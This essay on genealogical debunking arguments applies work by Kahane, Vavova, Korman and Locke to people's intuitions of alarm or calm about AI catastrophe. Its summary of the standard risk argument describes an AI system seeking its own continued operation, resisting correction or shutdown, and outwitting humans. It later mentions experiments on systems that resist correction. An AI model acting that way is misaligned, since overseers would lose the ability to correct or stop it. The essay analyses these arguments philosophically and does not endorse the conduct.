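# Genealogical debunking of intuitions about AI doom and AI safety

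## What a debunking argument about AI risk claims

Some researchers, executives and members of the public think that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or an equally severe and permanent loss of human control. Others think this is very unlikely. People often call this outcome "doom", though "AI catastrophe" is a plainer name. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, such as how fast the technology will improve and whether engineers can keep it under control. But people also argue about where one another's opinions come from. Philosophers call this kind of argument genealogical debunking and know it well, mostly from ethics and the philosophy of religion.

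An intuition is a judgment that seems true or likely to a person who has not inferred it from stated reasons. For example, a woman who has never read a paper on AI safety might watch a new system write a working program in a minute and feel that this will end in human extinction. Hers is an alarm intuition, the sense that advanced AI is likely to bring catastrophe. Critics of such alarm offer a causal explanation for it. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2025) writes that some people who know AI well warn of extinction and takeover on grounds that come more from science fiction than from science.

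Her neighbour uses a chatbot every day to draft letters, and finds talk of extinction faintly ridiculous. His calm intuition that advanced AI is unlikely to bring catastrophe is not inferred from anything either. Krishnan's *The AI vibe shift* describes a public conversation moving the same way, from apocalyptic forecasts towards something "more familiar — and manageable". Critics of calm offer a causal explanation too. They say that the neighbour has only encountered harmless systems, and that the lack of AI disasters so far has made him complacent.

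Each of these stories is a genealogy, a causal account of how someone came to hold a belief or an intuition. A genealogy becomes a debunking argument when a critic concludes from it that the belief is less justified than it seemed.

### The two premises

Srinivasan (2015), in *Genealogy of Belief*, notes for an Oxford class, describes debunking arguments as moving from a premise about what caused certain beliefs to a negative conclusion about how well supported they are. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the example of reading and believing a book about events on a distant planet, then learning that it is a novel and that the novelist had no information about any distant planet. You ought to stop believing what you read, because you have learned that your belief had no suitable connection with the events, even though nobody has shown that they did not happen.

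Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the common structure in two premises. Adapted to AI, with S for a person, p for the claim that catastrophe is likely (or that it is not), and X for the proposed cause, it runs:

1. X explains S's intuition that p.
2. X does not track the truth about AI catastrophe.
3. So the intuition gives S little or no reason to believe p.

Kahane calls the first of these the causal premise and the second the epistemic premise, and describes a process that fails to track the truth as "off track". The original version is about beliefs and draws a stronger conclusion, that they are "unjustified". The weaker conclusion suits AI better because an intuition is often only one of several things supporting a belief, and a cause may explain only part of an intuition's strength.

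The causal premise must show that a belief came from an off-track process, one that doesn't track the truth, and that no truth-tracking process also contributed to it. An off-track cause alone isn't enough, because most beliefs have one somewhere in their history. In Kahane's example, Einstein might never have taken up physics, and so never have believed the theory of relativity, if he had been a better musician. This doesn't make his belief in relativity any less justified. Similarly, if a film first led someone to think about AI and she then spent ten years reading the technical literature, the film may explain why she looked into the subject but not what she concluded.

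Kahane makes the same point using Karl Marx. One medical speculation traces Marx's ideas about alienation to a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Even if the disease did prompt those ideas, it may have led him to look for and find good reasons, which then sustained his belief. Or he may have found only rationalisations shaped by the same motive. A debunker has to rule out the first possibility, which takes more than an account of how the belief began.

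The epistemic premise clearly holds for someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin, because her method has no connection with the facts. Hardly anyone forms views about AI that way, and philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to track the facts in less clear cases. Some ask whether the facts help to explain the belief, and others ask whether the believer could easily have been wrong.

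### What follows if both premises hold

Epistemologists call the loss of justification in light of new information "defeat" and, following John Pollock, distinguish two kinds. Kelp gives an example of each in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*. In the first, you are about to leave for a concert when you get a message that a band member is ill and the show is cancelled. The message is a rebutting defeater because it gives you reason to think your belief that the concert will take place is false. In the second, you are looking at a surface that looks red when someone tells you that a red lamp is shining on it, so it would look red even if it were white. This information is an undercutting defeater because it removes your reason for thinking the surface is red without giving you reason to think it isn't. According to McGrath, a rebutting defeater targets the proposition, while an undercutting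 defeater targets the link between the proposition and its ground.

A debunking argument undercuts a belief by weakening the grounds for holding it, without showing that the belief is false. If someone showed convincingly that films produced a woman's alarm about AI, she would have less reason to trust her alarm, but AI might still be dangerous. A convincing demonstration that engineers can reliably control systems far more capable than themselves would be evidence against the danger itself, whatever had caused her alarm. People who use debunking arguments in public often write as though they had given evidence against the danger when they have only undercut a reason for believing in it.

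Kahane argues that a debunking argument can show that someone is not justified in believing p, but does not by itself show that p is false or justify believing not-p. At most, it improves the standing of not-p relative to p. A debunking argument can also undermine both sides of a dispute. If films explain a woman's alarm about AI and harmless chatbots explain her neighbour's calm, and neither cause tracks the truth, then both should rely on whatever other evidence they have.

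The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because it has a disreputable origin. In *The Archimedean Urge*, Srinivasan extends the point to justification. She argues that all our beliefs depend on contingent facts about ourselves, such as where we were born and what schooling we had, so a contingent origin alone does not make a belief false or unjustified.

Not every appeal to a belief's origins is fallacious, however. *The Genetic Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. We cannot check the possible continuations ourselves, so our only reason to trust its recommended move is that we understand the program that searches them. Klement, in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, adds that origins can also support a belief, when the best explanation of why people hold it is that it is true. If the best explanation of a researcher's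 alarm is that she saw something alarming in her experiments, the origin of her alarm is evidence that it is justified.

### Intuition, argument, number

A causal explanation of what someone thinks about AI risk has different implications for an intuition, an explicit argument and a published probability. Debunkers tend to treat these as a single thing, which they call "the fear" or "the complacency".

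A debunking argument has the most force against a belief that rests only on intuition. If someone's only reason to expect an AI catastrophe is that it seems likely to her, and that impression came from something irrelevant to the actual risk, she has no reason left to expect one.

An explicit argument is another matter. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out the usual one in steps:

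- People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, so its goals may differ from theirs.
- Whatever its final goals, a capable system is likely to seek certain means to them, such as continued operation and more resources. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.
- A system that can improve its own intelligence may come to surpass human intelligence quickly.
- When people notice that something is wrong and try to correct the system or shut it down, it may resist, because being altered or stopped would keep it from its goals.
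- If it is by then far more intelligent than they are, they are unlikely to regain control.

Anyone can inspect these steps, and they would be no stronger or weaker if their inventor had been obsessed with robot films since childhood. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* notes that a liar's testimony deserves little credit, but that whether an arguer is a liar has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

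The debunker's best reply at this point is that arguments start from premises, and people sometimes accept a premise only because it seems right. Kahane observes that reasons eventually run out, leaving only intuition. He is writing about ethics, and reasons run out later in arguments about AI, because experiments and the record of past systems bear on several of the steps above. But a reader who finds it simply obvious that a superintelligent system would outwit everyone is still relying on an intuition as a premise. A debunker may fairly challenge that premise, though she has to name it and show that nothing else supports it.

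A published p(doom), a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, combines arguments with judgment. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) cites a 2019 conversation in which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah put the chance of things going well by default at 90%. Shah argued, among other things, that AI systems would probably fail in smaller ways before they failed in fatal ones, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. Describing Shah's upbringing would not debunk these arguments. But arguments of this kind can't establish that the figure should be 90% rather than 80% or 97%. Choosing a number also takes judgment, and a debunking argument can examine where that judgment came from. Someone who adopts the figure without going through the reasons is also relying on testimony, so the source's track record and incentives matter.

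### The argument in public use

Ng's letter attributes AI risk claims to science fiction and also to the motives of companies that want governments to burden their competitors and entrepreneurs who want to excite investors. The introductory note to Pinker's *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes the psychologist's charge that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens with a list of feared catastrophes, from nuclear war through overpopulation to AI, and asks why so many people are always convinced that technology is about to destroy civilisation. It concedes, as debunkers do not always do, that each prediction has its own reasoning, which deserves separate evaluation.

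Debunking arguments also target doubts about AI risk. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy sort these doubts by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", look for their root causes, and hope to reveal the critics' motivations. They later grant that they cannot in good faith say whether any given sceptic has an ulterior motive. They also answer the sceptics' arguments one by one, combining debunking with ordinary rebuttal.

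*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough idea of how common such arguments are. The study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers nearly every episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a long-form interview show whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. Language models first condensed what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects. DeepSeek and Claude then separately wrote out the guest's conclusions, the premises behind each conclusion and the links between them, and GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and produced the final one. The study calls the result for each conclusion a reasoning chain. Where a guest had skipped a step that the argument needed, the models filled it in and marked it as implicit, which they did for 76% of the conclusions. Two doctoral students checked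 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation.

Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concern existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models grouped the chains on each side by causal mechanism. Four of the groups are about why people hold their beliefs about AI risk, and the table lists them with the largest group on each side.

| Mechanism | Side | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
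| Fiction and culture condition fear of AI | Optimistic | 2 | 2 |
| Talk of existential risk stems from status anxiety | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |
| Talk of doom is a religion-like error | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |
| Complacency and denial delay safety work | Pessimistic | 6 | 6 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |

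These counts show that debunking arguments occur in serious conversation, but that guests rarely base a conclusion about existential risk on one. The chain counts on the optimistic side of the catalogue add up to 101, and the three debunking entries account for four of these. The guests mostly argue about AI itself. When Koçak and colleagues traced disagreements between optimists and pessimists to their roots, about two-thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts, such as whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep up.

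The counts of six and two don't show that pessimists debunk more than optimists. The counts are too small. If the chains were independent draws, a count of two would be consistent with an expected count anywhere from about 0.2 to 7, and a count of six with one anywhere from about 2 to 13. The entries also differ in kind. The chain about fiction ends with the debunking claim that public fear is conditioned rather than rational. The chain about complacency ends with catastrophe becoming more likely because complacent people take too few precautions. Its premises could be used to debunk calm, but the speakers use them to predict what will happen.

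The method also has weaknesses. Both worker models supported only about three-quarters of the final mechanisms on existential risk, so an entry supported by a single chain is fragile. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disputes about the world from disputes about whether someone is entitled to a belief, which is the kind that debunking arguments raise. They analyse what guests said, which may differ from the reasoning that produced their opinions. Most importantly for the causal premise, the podcast shows that two guests blame fiction, but it cannot establish whether fiction actually frightened anybody.

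A debunking argument about AI risk, whether it targets alarm or calm, raises three questions. The first is whether the proposed cause really produces the intuition. Kahane complains of writers who propose a surprising hypothesis about a view's origins, then treat the hypothesis as established and the view as discredited. The second is whether the cause is connected with the truth about AI catastrophe. A cause can look disreputable and still carry information, as experience with today's systems might. The third is whether anything else supports the belief. The Blog of the APA's *why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) considers an attack on smoking bans which points out that Nazi Germany had one. The attack fails because the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming, and people would have found it even if the Nazi party had never existed.

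## When the origin of a belief undermines it

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate studies. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. The distinction separates sentences that are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", from sentences that are true because of how the world is. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen came to suspect that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and going to Oxford is not a reason to think the distinction is sound.

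Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, describes a general puzzle about the origins of beliefs. Nearly every belief owes something to upbringing, schooling or chance, so such influences can't all make beliefs irrational. But some of them clearly do undermine the beliefs they produce, so it can't be right to ignore them all.

Vavova defines an influence as irrelevant to a person's belief if it has shaped the belief but doesn't bear on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. For example, Elise's birth in San Francisco may have shaped her views on gay rights without bearing on whether they are correct, but it does bear on anyone's belief about where she was born. The definition leaves open whether an irrelevant influence undermines the belief. A critic who shows that a film's invented plot shaped someone's alarm about AI has found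 an irrelevant influence, but still has to show that it misled that person.

Some philosophers think Cohen had nothing to worry about. Ronald Dworkin held that a person's reasons are either good or bad, and that where he picked them up can't change that. If Cohen's reasons were good, he could be glad that he had gone to the right university. Vavova replies that evidence of your own error is still evidence. If you learn that a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should become less sure of it, even though facts about hypnotists have nothing to do with Maine.

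Another reassurance comes from permissivism, the view that the same evidence can make more than one conclusion rational. Two forecasters might reasonably reach different conclusions because they give different weight to theoretical arguments about AI and to the record of past technologies. Vavova answers that people can still violate their own standards. Someone who cares about consistency may slip into inconsistent beliefs through wishful thinking, and evidence that this has happened should worry her even if other people could rationally disagree.

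*You just believe that because* (White 2010) opens with a case in which the cause of a belief is also a reason for it. White believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. Cohen's years at Oxford, by contrast, caused him to accept the distinction without giving him a reason to. According to Vavova, White thinks such causes are troubling only because they draw attention to disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be bothered that people as able as he is reached the opposite conclusion from the same arguments. White tests this by imagining that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think they would reject the distinction if it had any. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the worry is still about disagreement, with people who might have existed.

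Vavova objects that an influence can distort everyone's thinking in the same way. If a dictator has brainwashed a whole population, nobody disagrees, but a citizen who learns of the brainwashing still has good reason to doubt her beliefs. Vavova therefore treats disagreement and irrelevant influence as two sources of evidence of error, neither reducible to the other.

The brainwashing case seems to show that Vavova is right about the general point, but White's view fits much of what people say about AI. An alarmed researcher who is told "You would be calm if you had joined a different company" learns little beyond what she already knew, that informed people disagree. A causal story adds something when it indicates which of them has made a mistake.

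### Good reason to think oneself mistaken

Vavova's own proposal starts from an imagined experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that it works. Then the experimenters email to say that half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that made them find the data compelling, and that they can't tell you which half you were in. You can't reassure yourself by remembering how compelling the data looked, because they would have looked compelling either way.

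One of the experimenters, who has read the same data, could conceivably have been influenced by subliminal cues too. But she has no reason to think so, whereas you have learned that there is an even chance that you were. Vavova concludes that evidence of an irrelevant influence matters when it makes error probable, not merely possible.

This leads to Vavova's Good Independent Reason Principle: to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about something, you must revise your confidence in it accordingly, as far as you can. Being mistaken here includes being irrational, unreliable or overconfident, as well as believing something false. A reason is independent if it does not rest on the belief in question or on the arguments and evidence for it. How much to revise depends on how strongly the belief was influenced and how good the evidence of that influence is.

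A stricter principle would require people to revise their beliefs whenever they lack independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White thinks something like this underlies worries such as Cohen's, and distrusts it because it leads to general scepticism, since nobody can check all their faculties at once without using some of them. Vavova agrees that it fails, and argues that the weaker principle handles the worrying cases without it.

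Which principle we accept determines who has to produce evidence in an argument about AI. Under the stricter one, a critic could unsettle an alarmed person just by asking how she knows that films haven't influenced her. Under Vavova's, the critic needs evidence that films did influence her and that they tend to mislead people about the question in dispute. The same goes for a critic who tells a calm person that he is complacent.

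Cohen himself should have become less confident. He had chosen Oxford more or less on a whim and thought Harvard just as good a place to learn philosophy. If there is a fact of the matter about the distinction, one of the two universities was leading its students into error, and he had no reason independent of the dispute to think it was Harvard. Vavova adds that he could have kept his belief if he had known, for example, that the leading philosopher at Harvard was very charismatic and the one at Oxford dull, because Harvard students would then have been more likely to follow their teacher for bad reasons.

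An AI researcher could be in either position if she learns that she would have been calm about AI had she joined a different laboratory. If she considers the two laboratories equally good places to learn about the risk, she should lose some confidence in her view. If her own laboratory tests whether AI systems obey instructions to shut down, while the other designs recommendation software, she has an independent reason to trust what she learned at her own.

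### Whether the facts explain the belief

Vavova's principle covers what people should do once they have evidence of error, but not when a story about a belief's origin amounts to such evidence. One proposal is an explanatory test of whether the belief has a suitable explanatory connection to the facts it is about. Its main rival is a safety test of whether the believer could easily have been wrong. "Safety" here is a term from epistemology, unrelated to AI safety.

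In *An Explanationist Account of Genealogical Defeat*, Korman and Locke use a series of cases to refine the explanatory test. In one case, NAMIBIA, Nysha reads in a book that there are monarch butterflies in Namibia, and believes it. She then learns that the author had never been to Namibia, read about it or met anyone who had been there, and was making things up to get a book published. She should give up her belief. A natural explanation is that no fact about Namibian butterflies helped produce it.

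The simplest explanatory test generalises from this. A belief is defeated if you are not rationally permitted to believe that the fact it is about explains why you hold it. Korman and Locke call this version naive, and a second case, SUNRISE, shows why. Sonny believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. He realises that tomorrow's sunrise can't help explain his belief, since it hasn't happened yet. This obviously gives him no reason to doubt that the sun will rise.

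The naive test would debunk every belief about the future, including beliefs about tomorrow's weather. It would therefore debunk both sides of the dispute about AI, because neither a future AI catastrophe nor a future in which people live safely alongside advanced AI can have caused what anyone believes now.

### Whether the believer could easily have been wrong

The safety test gives the right result for both Nysha and Sonny. Nysha's belief fails the test because her author might have invented any other animal, so she could easily have been wrong. Sonny's belief passes because the sun could not easily have failed to rise.

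Korman and Locke's third case, FERMAT, is harder for it. Fred believes Fermat's Last Theorem because, as he recalls, a mathematician friend told him that someone had proved it. He then learns that his informant was a member of the Fermat Society, a group of Fermat's descendants who don't know whether a proof exists but profit from the theorem's fame by telling everyone that it does. They chose Fred because he likes to impress people with mathematical trivia, and they always convince the people they target.

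Fred should give up his belief. But from his own point of view, he could not easily have been wrong, because the theorem is necessarily true if it is true at all, and the Society would have led him to believe it whatever happened. He can reply that the theorem may be false only if he already doubts it, and the safety test was supposed to explain why he should doubt it.

Beliefs about AI can have the same structure. A man might grow up in a community that teaches every child that AI is bound to destroy humanity. He thinks that in every realistic course of events, the catastrophe happens and he grows up expecting it, so he will judge his belief to be safe. Someone whose community taught him just as thoroughly that machines can never be dangerous would also judge his belief to be safe. Yet either man should doubt his belief if he learns that the founders of his community knew nothing about AI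 and invented the doctrine to keep members from leaving.

In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) defend the thesis that evidence can undercut a belief only if it gives you reason to doubt that the belief is safe or that it is sensitive. A belief is sensitive if you would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false.

They answer cases like Fred's by broadening safety, so that a belief is safe only if it comes from a method that could not easily have led you wrong about *similar* propositions either. Suppose someone works out tips using unreliable rules that happen to give the right answer for 20% of $9.98. Her belief about that bill is unsafe because the same rules would give wrong answers for other bills. Or suppose Jan uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime, and learns that it was stuck on the answer "prime" during his last ten queries, all of which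 happened to be about primes. He couldn't have been wrong about those ten numbers, since a prime number is necessarily prime. But he could easily have typed in a composite number, and the computer would have given the same answer.

Fred could be in Jan's position, if his method is to believe whatever people with something to gain tell him about mathematics. Korman and Locke point out that this depends on whether his method is described as believing testimony, believing people with ulterior motives, or believing members of the Fermat Society. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such descriptions the generality problem. Clarke-Doane and Baras accept that they have no solution, and argue that every serious theory of knowledge probably faces the same problem. They add that any belief will count as unsafe under some description of the person's method and, if it is true, as safe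 under another.

This lets each side of the AI dispute choose a description that favours it. A critic may describe a woman's alarm about AI as "reacting to a new technology" and point to earlier technologies that frightened people needlessly. The woman may describe her method as "working out what a more capable agent could do", which has a different record. The critic's list of false alarms counts against her only to the extent that she formed her view in the same way as the people who raised them.

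On the wider notion of safety, the belief of the man from the alarmed community counts as unsafe even if an AI catastrophe is unavoidable. He would have accepted whatever the community taught about vaccines or nuclear power, and could easily have ended up with false beliefs about those. His belief also fails the sensitivity condition, since he would have held it even if AI had been harmless. But sensitivity is too much to demand of every belief about the future. Sonny would still expect the sun to rise tomorrow even if some undetected event were going to stop it. Clarke-Doane and Baras can allow for this, because their thesis gives only a necessary condition for evidence to undercut a belief. They don't hold that every reason to doubt a belief's sensitivity undercuts it.

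The fact that someone could easily have been wrong doesn't always undermine their belief either. In another of Clarke-Doane and Baras's examples, a mad scientist was going to put your brain in a vat unless a die landed on six, and it landed on six. You came close to having false beliefs about your own hands, but that is no reason to doubt that you have them. Korman makes a similar point about coincidences. If a teacher finds that all thirty students on next term's roster are called Sam, the roster is still good evidence that they are, even though this is an enormous coincidence. By the same reasoning, a researcher who almost skipped the talk that convinced her AI is dangerous doesn't need to doubt what she learned there.

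### Repairing the explanatory test

Because the safety test has these difficulties, Korman and Locke return to the explanatory test and examine three revisions meant to keep it from undermining beliefs about the future.

The domain repair requires only that some fact *from the same domain* explains the belief. Past sunrises help explain Sonny's belief, and they belong to the same domain as tomorrow's sunrise, that of facts about sunrises. But every fact belongs to many domains. Tomorrow's sunrise is also a fact about tomorrow, and no fact about tomorrow explains what Sonny believes today. If the explanation has to draw on every domain the belief is about, Sonny's belief fails the test again. If one domain is enough, Nysha's belief passes too easily, because her author's use of the word "Namibia" traces back through a chain of speakers to the country itself, which makes at least one fact about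 Namibia part of the history of her belief. Similarly, the existence of real computers helps explain a film about a murderous computer, but that doesn't make the film evidence about real computers.

*Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity*, which rejects the domain test for other reasons, suggests a way to defend the stricter version against the problem about the future. The paper counts the conditional "if the sun has risen every day so far, it will probably rise tomorrow" as a fact about future sunrises. This conditional is already true, so it can help to explain Sonny's belief. The parallel claim about AI would be that if companies go on building more capable systems by present methods, people will probably lose control of them. But the two sides disagree about this claim, while everyone accepts the one about the sun. The defense therefore helps an alarmed person only if she already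 has good grounds for believing the conditional about AI.

The third-factor repair allows a belief to stand if some further fact explains both the belief and its truth. The positions and motions of the earth and the sun in the distant past help explain both tomorrow's sunrise and the past sunrises that led Sonny to expect it. Korman describes how philosophers use this idea to defend moral beliefs. For example, feeding children helps them survive, which may explain both why evolution left us believing that it is good to feed them and why it is good.

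This is too easy to satisfy if stated loosely. The Big Bang helps explain everything, including Nysha's belief and any butterflies in Namibia. But Korman and Locke think the repair fails even with better third factors. In their example, CLOUD CHAMBER, Jack hears that a proton has just gone through a cloud chamber, a device in which particles leave visible trails, and automatically believes that there is now a streak in it. He then learns that a mad neuroscientist who knew no physics implanted this tendency in him because she liked the sound of the words "proton" and "streak". Jack should stop trusting his belief, even though the proton explains both the belief and the streak.

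Citing a third factor that explains both alarm about AI and an eventual catastrophe is not enough by itself to defend the alarm. The difficulty of specifying what we want from a machine, for instance, might explain both why some engineers are worried and why a catastrophe would eventually happen. But suppose someone has conditioned Jack to feel dread whenever he hears the phrase "neural network". He hears that a company has trained a huge neural network and at once feels that disaster is coming. Even if that network were going to cause a disaster, and so explained both the disaster and his dread, the dread would be worthless as evidence once he knew about the conditioning.

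Korman and Locke favour the third repair, which is based on whether the facts that explain a belief support it, either by entailing it or by making it reasonable, as past sunrises make it reasonable to expect another. They judge support relative to everything else the person ought to believe, so Nysha's past experience of non-fiction no longer supports trusting this book once she knows that the author was inventing things.

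The case SWITCHES leads to a last refinement. Sonya is in a bright room and can't tell whether the light comes from lamps or a skylight. She sees a switch labelled "lights" in the "on" position and concludes that the lamps are on. Then she learns that the switch controls the lamps in a different room. Suppose the lamps in her room are in fact on. That fact helps explain her belief, since she needed light to see the switch, and nothing could support her belief better. But she was relying on the switch rather than on that fact.

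Korman and Locke therefore end up defending a principle about the facts that a person *treats as reasons* for a belief. If she is not entitled to think that those facts support the belief, given everything else she ought to believe, then the belief is defeated.

People can treat a fact as a reason without being aware of it. Korman and Locke's examples include someone who washes her hands on coming home without thinking about having come home, and an employer who unknowingly holds a foreign-sounding name against an applicant. The principle can therefore be applied to intuitions, which by definition don't come with stated reasons. An engineer who feels uneasy about a system may be responding to dozens of small oddities in its behaviour that she couldn't list.

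A person can also respond to a fact through someone else. If Edmund's mother sees on the news that the temperature fell well below freezing and tells him so, he is responding to the cold night when he concludes that there is ice on the pond. Suppose instead that she wrongly guesses the night was warm and tells him it froze in order to deceive him. What she says is true, but he is no longer responding to the temperature. Someone alarmed by an executive's warnings could be in either situation. She is responding partly to his engineers' findings if he was passing them on, but not if he privately thought the technology harmless and was trying to impress investors, even if the technology turns out to be dangerous.

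### Objections to the support-based principle

*Genealogical Defeat and Ontological Sparsity* objects that the support-based account doesn't explain why beliefs lose their standing. Support depends on everything else the person ought to believe, which may include that the origin of her belief has undermined it, and that is what the principle was meant to settle. Korman and Locke have some sympathy with a similar complaint, that their account is trivial, but they answer that it would be strange if debunking did not come down to which facts support which beliefs. Their answer seems reasonable, and it means that a critic can't use the origin of an intuition about AI to avoid the question of what counts as evidence about AI. She needs to answer that question before she can say whether the origin is a bad one.

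In *Debunking Debunking*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2023) object to explanatory tests of every kind. In their main example, a random cosmic event gives a child called Gabby the belief that ripe Gala apples are red, and fixes it so firmly that nothing could strengthen or weaken it. Later she sees plenty of ripe Gala apples, all red, and eventually she learns about the cosmic event. Her experience of apples plays no part in explaining her belief, which would have been the same without it. But she has seen the apples, and Bourget and Mendelovici conclude that her belief is still in good standing.

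One proposal is to assess each justification separately. A justification *J* supports a belief *P* only if *J* is more probable when *P* is true than when it is false, or p(*J* | *P*) > p(*J* | not-*P*). If someone learns that this condition doesn't hold, that justification is debunked for them. Gabby is more likely to have seen red Gala apples if Gala apples are red, so what she has seen still counts. Where a belief rests on intuition alone, *J* is the fact that the person has the intuition. A woman's alarm about AI therefore supports her belief in a coming catastrophe only if she would be more likely to feel it if AI were heading for catastrophe than if it were not. This version can be applied to beliefs about the future, since the condition can hold whether or not the event has happened yet.

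The practical difference between the two accounts is small. When Korman and Locke call a belief defeated, they mean defeated on its current grounds, and they allow that the person may have other good grounds available. For example, a man whose childhood nightmares left him with a dread of AI that no argument could shift might later come across strong experimental evidence that advanced systems resist correction. On both accounts, the experiments may give him a reason to expect a catastrophe, though the nightmares don't. But he can't cite the strength of his dread as a sign of how good the experiments are.

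### What would debunk an intuition about AI catastrophe

An intuition about AI catastrophe is about the future, but past and present facts can support it, as past sunrises support Sonny's belief. These facts include how today's systems behave, how engineers train them, how much companies spend on making them more capable, and how people have coped with dangerous technologies before. A debunker has to show that the person was not responding to any fact that supports the intuition.

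The woman from earlier watches an AI system write a working program in a minute and feels that this will end in human extinction. Suppose her feeling comes entirely from a film whose screenwriter knew nothing about AI and made a computer the villain because it was cheap to put on screen. Then she is in Nysha's position, because her feeling traces back to someone who was making things up. Once she learns this, she should stop relying on the feeling.

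Suppose instead that the screenwriter of the same film had spent a year with researchers and built his plot around failures they had seen in real systems. Facts about AI then reach her through the film, much as the cold night reached Edmund through his mother. They may be distorted, and a critic can fairly ask how much the writer exaggerated. But tracing her alarm to the film is not enough to undermine it, because the critic must also consider where the film's plot came from.

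Suppose instead that the film had no influence on her and she was responding to seeing an AI system write a working program. Her intuition would then be a response to a fact about AI. That fact is good evidence that such systems are becoming capable, but much weaker evidence that people will lose control of them. If there is a problem with her intuition, it is that it goes further than the fact warrants. Pointing this out is ordinary criticism of how she weighs evidence, and explaining her psychology adds little to it.

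Calm about AI can arise in the same three ways. One man may be calm because a teacher who knew nothing about the subject once told his class that machines can only do what people tell them to. A second may have picked up, second hand, the judgment of engineers who have studied the problem. A third may be calm because the chatbot he uses has never harmed him, which is a fact about AI but may not tell him much about more powerful systems. Only the first man's calm has no support anywhere in its history.

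Many people couldn't say where their intuition about AI came from. Under Vavova's principle, such a person can keep her intuition for now, because not knowing its source gives her no positive reason to think she is mistaken. Under Korman and Locke's principle, whether she can keep it depends on whether she is entitled to assume that she is responding to facts that support it. They allow that people may be entitled to believe some things without evidence. Someone who works with AI systems every day has a better claim to that assumption than someone who has only seen them in films.

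### Premises that undermine too much

The naive explanatory test fails because it would undermine far more beliefs than its user intends. Other premises in arguments about AI have the same fault, and the table lists some that a critic of alarm might use.

| Premise | What else it would undermine | What the critic would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe hasn't happened, so it can't have caused the belief | Every belief about the future, including the belief that AI will turn out well | That no present fact supporting the belief played a part either |
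| Nothing like it has ever happened | Every forecast of a first, from the first moon landing to the first safe superintelligent system | That people who made forecasts in this way have usually been wrong |
| She would think otherwise if she had grown up elsewhere | Most political and philosophical beliefs, and many scientific ones | That her surroundings were a worse place to learn about AI than the alternative |
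| Human minds evolved in a world without AI | Every intuition about aircraft, software or banking | A specific bias that would produce alarm even if AI were harmless |

Each premise in the left-hand column is true, or true of many people, but applies equally to calm about AI. A calm person also has a belief about a future involving machines that nobody has built yet, and would probably think otherwise if he had grown up somewhere else. A critic who uses one of these premises only against alarm must justify this by identifying a fault that the alarm has and ordinary, well-founded forecasts lack. The additions in the right-hand column are attempts to identify such a fault, and each needs evidence.

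Someone could accept the wider consequences and say that nobody can forecast the effects of a radically new technology. That position is respectable if it rests on evidence, such as a long record of confident predictions that failed, which would be the kind of independent reason Vavova has in mind. But anyone who takes it has to give up their own forecasts too, including the forecast that AI will probably be fine.

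### When an origin is a reason to look again

Often a person can't tell whether to keep an intuition or stop relying on it, because she knows that something may have influenced her but not how much. In these cases the origin of the belief is a reason to investigate further, but too weak a reason to give the belief up.

Suppose a researcher's father worked at a nuclear plant that had a serious accident when she was a child. She now studies test results from advanced AI systems and has concluded that a catastrophe is likely. A colleague suggests that the accident has left her too ready to expect disaster from complicated machines. He could be right, but he has no evidence that it affected how she read these results. Abandoning her conclusion because of his suggestion would be an overreaction, but she should check whether he is right if she can do so easily.

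She can try to investigate the influence itself, for instance by checking whether she has overestimated the dangers of other technologies in the past. How worrying an origin is depends on how precisely one can describe it. A frightening childhood event is a reason for mild concern at most, whereas a record of overestimating the risk of every industrial technology she has assessed would be a reason to lower her confidence straight away. Often, though, nobody can measure how a childhood event affected a person's judgment decades later.

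In that case she can look for more evidence about AI. The more she has, the less it matters what first inclined her towards her conclusion. She can also show the results she already has to people without that history, and not tell them her own interpretation. If they are as worried as she is, the accident probably did little to distort her reading. If they see nothing alarming, she has an independent reason to doubt herself, which her colleague's remark did not give her.

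## Science fiction as the source of alarm

Critics who trace alarm about AI to a bad source usually name science fiction. Andrew Ng does, and so do the two podcast guests who said that fiction has conditioned the public to be afraid. Isaac Asimov, who wrote many of the best-known robot stories, had already named the fear of humanlike machines the "Frankenstein complex", as Musa Giuliano (2020) recounts in *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence*.

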